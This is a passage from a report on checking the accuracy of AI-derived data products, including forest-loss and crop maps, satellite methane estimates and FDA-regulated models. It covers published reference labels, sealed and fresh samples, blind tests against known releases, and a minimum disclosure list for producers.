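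The timing is uncertain. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work on AI. The draft also applies to what companies submit, not to the agency's own use of AI. The number of AI uses the FDA reported grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

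Even when a draft is nonbinding, drug companies must still follow existing law. Under the manufacturing rules, a company's quality control unit is responsible for the finished drug no matter which software inspected the vials. Regulators can also attach conditions to a particular tool, as the EMA did when it limited its approval of AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy reader, to one locked version.

National statistics offices have their own framework, which grew out of a machine-learning project at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In *A Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms*, Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) ask offices to judge an algorithm on five qualities: accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. The framework supplements offices' existing quality rules and is also voluntary.

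Judging all five qualities together helps an office that is choosing between a model and human coders. Suppose a model takes a day to assign occupation codes that would take clerks three months, but makes slightly more errors. The office might reasonably prefer the model, because it could publish sooner and spend some of the savings on a reference sample. But the office can't tell from a score for each quality whether the errors bias a particular total. A model could produce the same codes on every run, at low cost, and overstate the number of nurses each time.

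| Standard | Who should act | Main demand | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOS protocol, by Tyukavina and colleagues | Map makers | Probability sample, public labels, areas estimated from the sample | None, though journals and climate programs may insist on parts of it |
| FDA draft guidance | Drug companies | Evidence of credibility in proportion to the risk | None, though existing drug law still applies |
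| FDA and EMA principles | Drug developers | Good practice when using AI to generate evidence | None |
| UNECE framework | Statistics offices | Assessment of five qualities | None |

Countries have obligations for their forest reports, and companies covered by the EU Deforestation Regulation have obligations for their goods, but these obligations don't cover the map.

### A public reference set with every map

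Even map producers who follow the CEOS protocol can't anticipate every regression that users will run. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that producers publish, with each map, a random sample of reference labels that were kept out of the training data. Any user could then correct a regression coefficient with prediction-powered inference. If a producer doesn't provide these labels, Lu and colleagues advise users to create their own where possible, for instance by examining satellite images at random points. The sample can be stratified or clustered as long as users know the design.

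Patrick Behrer, an economist at the World Bank, supports the proposal in the bank's *Improving satellite data for economists*. He stresses that the proposal means publishing the individual labels, and that an error matrix is not a substitute for them.

The clearing example shows why. The map shows 5,000 hectares of clearing, of which 1,000 are false, and omits 3,800 hectares that were cleared. Suppose half of the region is protected, and a researcher wants to know whether protection reduces clearing. The map shows 1,000 hectares of clearing in the protected half and 4,000 in the other. The false detections are split equally between the halves, but the researcher doesn't know where the omissions are.

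| | Mapped clearing | True clearing if omissions are split equally | True clearing if all omissions are in the protected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected half | 1,000 ha | 2,400 ha | 4,300 ha |
| Unprotected half | 4,000 ha | 5,400 ha | 3,500 ha |

The error matrix is the same in both cases. In the first, protected land has less than half as much clearing as the rest, and in the second it has more. The researcher could use the individual labels and their locations to count how many of the omitted points fall in protected land.

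The locations are essential here, but privacy or ownership sometimes prevents map makers from publishing exact coordinates. The CEOS protocol allows them to release the labels without coordinates in those cases. An outsider can then recalculate the accuracy figures but can't tell which points are protected, close to a road or on steep ground. The map makers could add a few such facts to each label, or run calculations for outside researchers. Anyone working with the US Forest Service's inventory plots, whose exact locations are secret, needs an arrangement like this.

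A global reference set will also have few points in any one place. If 2,000 points are spread evenly over the world's land, a country with 0.5% of that land gets about ten. Tyukavina and colleagues encourage users to reassess a global map for their own region. The published set would still save them work, because they could copy its labeling rules and add local points to it, provided they kept track of each point's chance of selection.

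### When developers train on the public labels

The main objection to publishing reference labels is that developers will train on them. Good labels are scarce, and a team building the next map will want every label it can find. If the team trained on the reference labels, the correction would be too small, as in the house-price test.

Suppose a new version of the clearing map again shows 5,000 hectares when the truth is 7,800. Because the model was trained on the public points, the shortfall estimated from those points is 700 hectares instead of 2,800. The corrected estimate would be 5,700 hectares, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

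This problem doesn't affect the map that the labels came with. Its makers finished training before anyone could download the labels, so users can keep correcting that version. The labels remain correct, so anyone can still estimate the cleared area from them alone. A large gap between that estimate and the corrected one would be a warning sign. But with 500 random points, the margin of error for labels alone is about 2,350 hectares, so a gap of 2,100 hectares could easily be due to chance. The objection is therefore a reason not to reuse old labels for new models, but only a weak reason to keep them secret from the start.

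One safeguard against models that learn from the published labels is to keep some labels secret. With 1,000 labels, a producer could publish 500, withhold 500, and compare a new map's error rates on the two halves. If the map were wrong at 4.8% of the withheld points but only 1.2% of the public ones, the comparison would usually reveal the problem. If the rates were 4.8% and 3.6%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in six. Withholding half the labels also widens the margin of error on outside users' corrected estimates by about 40%. The producer has to hide the locations as well as the labels, since a rival who knows where the points are can label them from the same images.

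Another option is to give the sealed labels to a third party, such as a university or a statistics office. Map developers would send it their maps, researchers would send it their regressions, and it would return corrected results. This gives outside users the precision of the full sample, but someone must pay for staff and secure computers, and researchers must wait. The third party also has to limit how often a developer can submit a map, because a developer who sees the scores for a hundred slightly different maps can choose the one that best fits the sealed labels without seeing them.

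Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the labels. The CEOS protocol calls for public labels partly so that users can review them and report problems. In the dispute over European harvests, critics could question how interpreters had dated each felling because they knew which images the interpreters had used.

The safest approach is to draw a fresh random sample after each new model is finished. The model can't have trained on labels that didn't exist, and the producer can publish the whole sample immediately. The producer can then add the old labels to the next model's training data. But each release requires paying for new labels. If an annual map needs 1,000 labels at $50 each, labeling alone costs $50,000 a year. Tyukavina and colleagues identify the lack of dedicated money for updates as a major obstacle to stage 4.

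Fresh samples seem the best default for annual maps and for text, where someone can label a stored image or document in minutes. Sealed labels make more sense where each one is very expensive or impossible to replace, such as a panel's verdict on an old biopsy. In either case, the published set must be a probability sample. In the crop-map study, 1,000 conveniently located labels could be worth fewer than 100 random ones.

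### Blind tests with known answers

All these arrangements rely on people to supply the correct label, but for methane, researchers can check estimates against a known release of gas. Methane is an invisible greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites, among other places. Some satellites can detect large plumes because the gas absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. Analysts then use software and wind data to estimate the leak rate in tonnes per hour. To test the whole process, researchers release gas through a meter as a satellite passes over, without telling the analysts how much, if any, they released.

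*Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test in the Arizona desert. Five teams of analysts detected 71% of the methane releases, which ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 tonnes an hour, and three quarters of their estimates were within 50% of the metered rate.

A larger test followed, with nine satellite systems, six teams and 82 releases (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024, *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*). When gas was flowing, the teams detected it in 46 of 87 usable results. They raised no false alarms in the 34 usable results with no gas. Just over half of their estimates were within 50% of the metered rate. The detection rate depends on how many small releases the organizers include, so the lower rate in this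 test doesn't mean that satellites had become worse.

The blind test covers the sensor, the software and the analysts together, and it checks their results against a meter, which is more trustworthy than an expert looking at a picture. But the teams knew where to look, and bare desert is an easy background. Even if the 34 results without a false alarm were independent, they would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. They weren't independent, because several teams analyzed the same releases. At a rate of 8%, a program that scanned 10,000 sites, of which 100 were leaking, could raise nearly 800 false alarms. The releases also aren't a random sample of real leaks, so the results can't be used to correct a national methane total, and a blind test can complement a reference sample but can't replace one.

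Other fields could copy the method if someone knows the answer and can keep it hidden until the model's output has been submitted. Protein scientists have done this since 1994 in a regular competition called CASP, where teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

Forest mapping is a good candidate for blind tests because forestry companies know when and where they felled trees. They could give their records to an independent body that would release them only after map makers had submitted their results. A few such tests before and after 2015, with thinnings as well as clear-cuts, would have shown whether the European map had become more sensitive. The companies would have to provide all their felling records, or let the independent body choose among them, so they couldn't pick only the easy sites. Crop mapping could use subsidy declarations in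 the same way if the organizers could catch false ones.

For text, an agency could mix complaints with known answers into the files it sends to a model. Invented complaints would probably be too tidy. Real ones would be better if billing records later showed whether the company had overcharged the customer, though this tests something slightly different, because a customer can complain about a correct bill. The test complaints must also be new, because the model may have seen older ones in training.

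Liver biopsy scores are harder to audit because nobody can create a sample with a known ballooning score, which is itself a pathologist's judgment. An auditor could slip in the same slide twice to test whether AIM-NASH and its human reviewer are consistent, but this would not show whether their scores are correct. Poverty maps are easier to audit. An agency that commissions a new household survey could require map makers to submit their predictions before it publishes the results, at almost no extra cost.

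### A minimum disclosure list

Most producers will not run blind tests, and many will not publish a full reference set. The list below is the minimum a user needs to judge an AI-derived data product. It is the author's inference from the failures described in earlier sections, and no standards body has adopted it.

| What to disclose | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| The target quantity, with its definition, thresholds and dates | People could read a 41% fall in forest loss and a 12% fall in deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon as rival estimates of the same thing |
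| The model version behind each value | A more sensitive map made European harvests appear to surge |
| The sampling design, including who labeled the units and whether the model trained on them | Labels from large parcels made a crop classifier look much better than it was |
| Corrected and uncorrected estimates, with margins of error | The second version of the EU's forest map shows 541 million hectares more forest than its own reference sample indicates |
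| Error by subgroup, with the number of labels in each | The Hansen map's errors differed between dense and dry forests in Africa, which could bias a study of gold mining |
| Unsuitable uses | An importer could drop a coffee farmer because of a map whose accuracy at the scale of a farm is unknown |

The data file should give the version next to each value. As the harvest dispute showed, users can miss a warning on a download page. A column giving the method for each year would be harder to overlook, and software could require confirmation before drawing a line through values from two versions. For text, the version includes the prompt and settings. Researchers should also report how many prompts they tried.

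Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected estimates lets users see how much the correction matters. If the two are close, users who can't make their own correction have some reassurance, at least about the total. If they are far apart, users know not to rely on pixel counts. The uncorrected figure should never appear alone, because people will quote it.

Reporting errors by subgroup is the most demanding item because each subgroup needs its own labels. If a model is wrong about 10% of the time, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 randomly sampled labels. Doing so for each of ten regions would take nearly 1,400. A producer with fewer labels can report errors for a few large groups and state how many labels each contains. Publishing the labels would be better still, since users could then form the groups that matter to them.

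A small producer, such as a student or a local charity, can complete four of the six items in perhaps a day by writing down what they already know about their map, including what it was meant to show, which model produced it, how the labels were chosen and which uses would worry them. The two items about estimates and errors need a reference sample, but a modest one is feasible if interpreters can label points from images. At 15 minutes each, 100 random points take 25 hours, and they would estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about six percentage points. If each label needs half a day in the field, the same sample takes 50 working days, which is more than many small groups can spare.

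A rule that banned products without a reference sample would keep some useful local maps from being published and would favor companies and large agencies. Letting small producers write "no reference sample" in the relevant places would be better. Users would then know that they have what the CEOS protocol calls an untested hypothesis, and could decide whether that is good enough.

The FDA's two risk ratings, one for a model's influence on a decision and one for the consequences of an error, suggest who should pay for more checking. A charity may map wetlands to show volunteers where to look for frogs, and an error would do little harm. If a ministry then uses the same map to refuse building permits, both ratings rise. The ministry created the added risk, so it should pay for the reference sample and for inspecting the disputed plots. Journals and funders can apply the same rule to research.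 They can ask for the labels when a paper's main result depends on a model's outputs, and accept a short statement when it does not.
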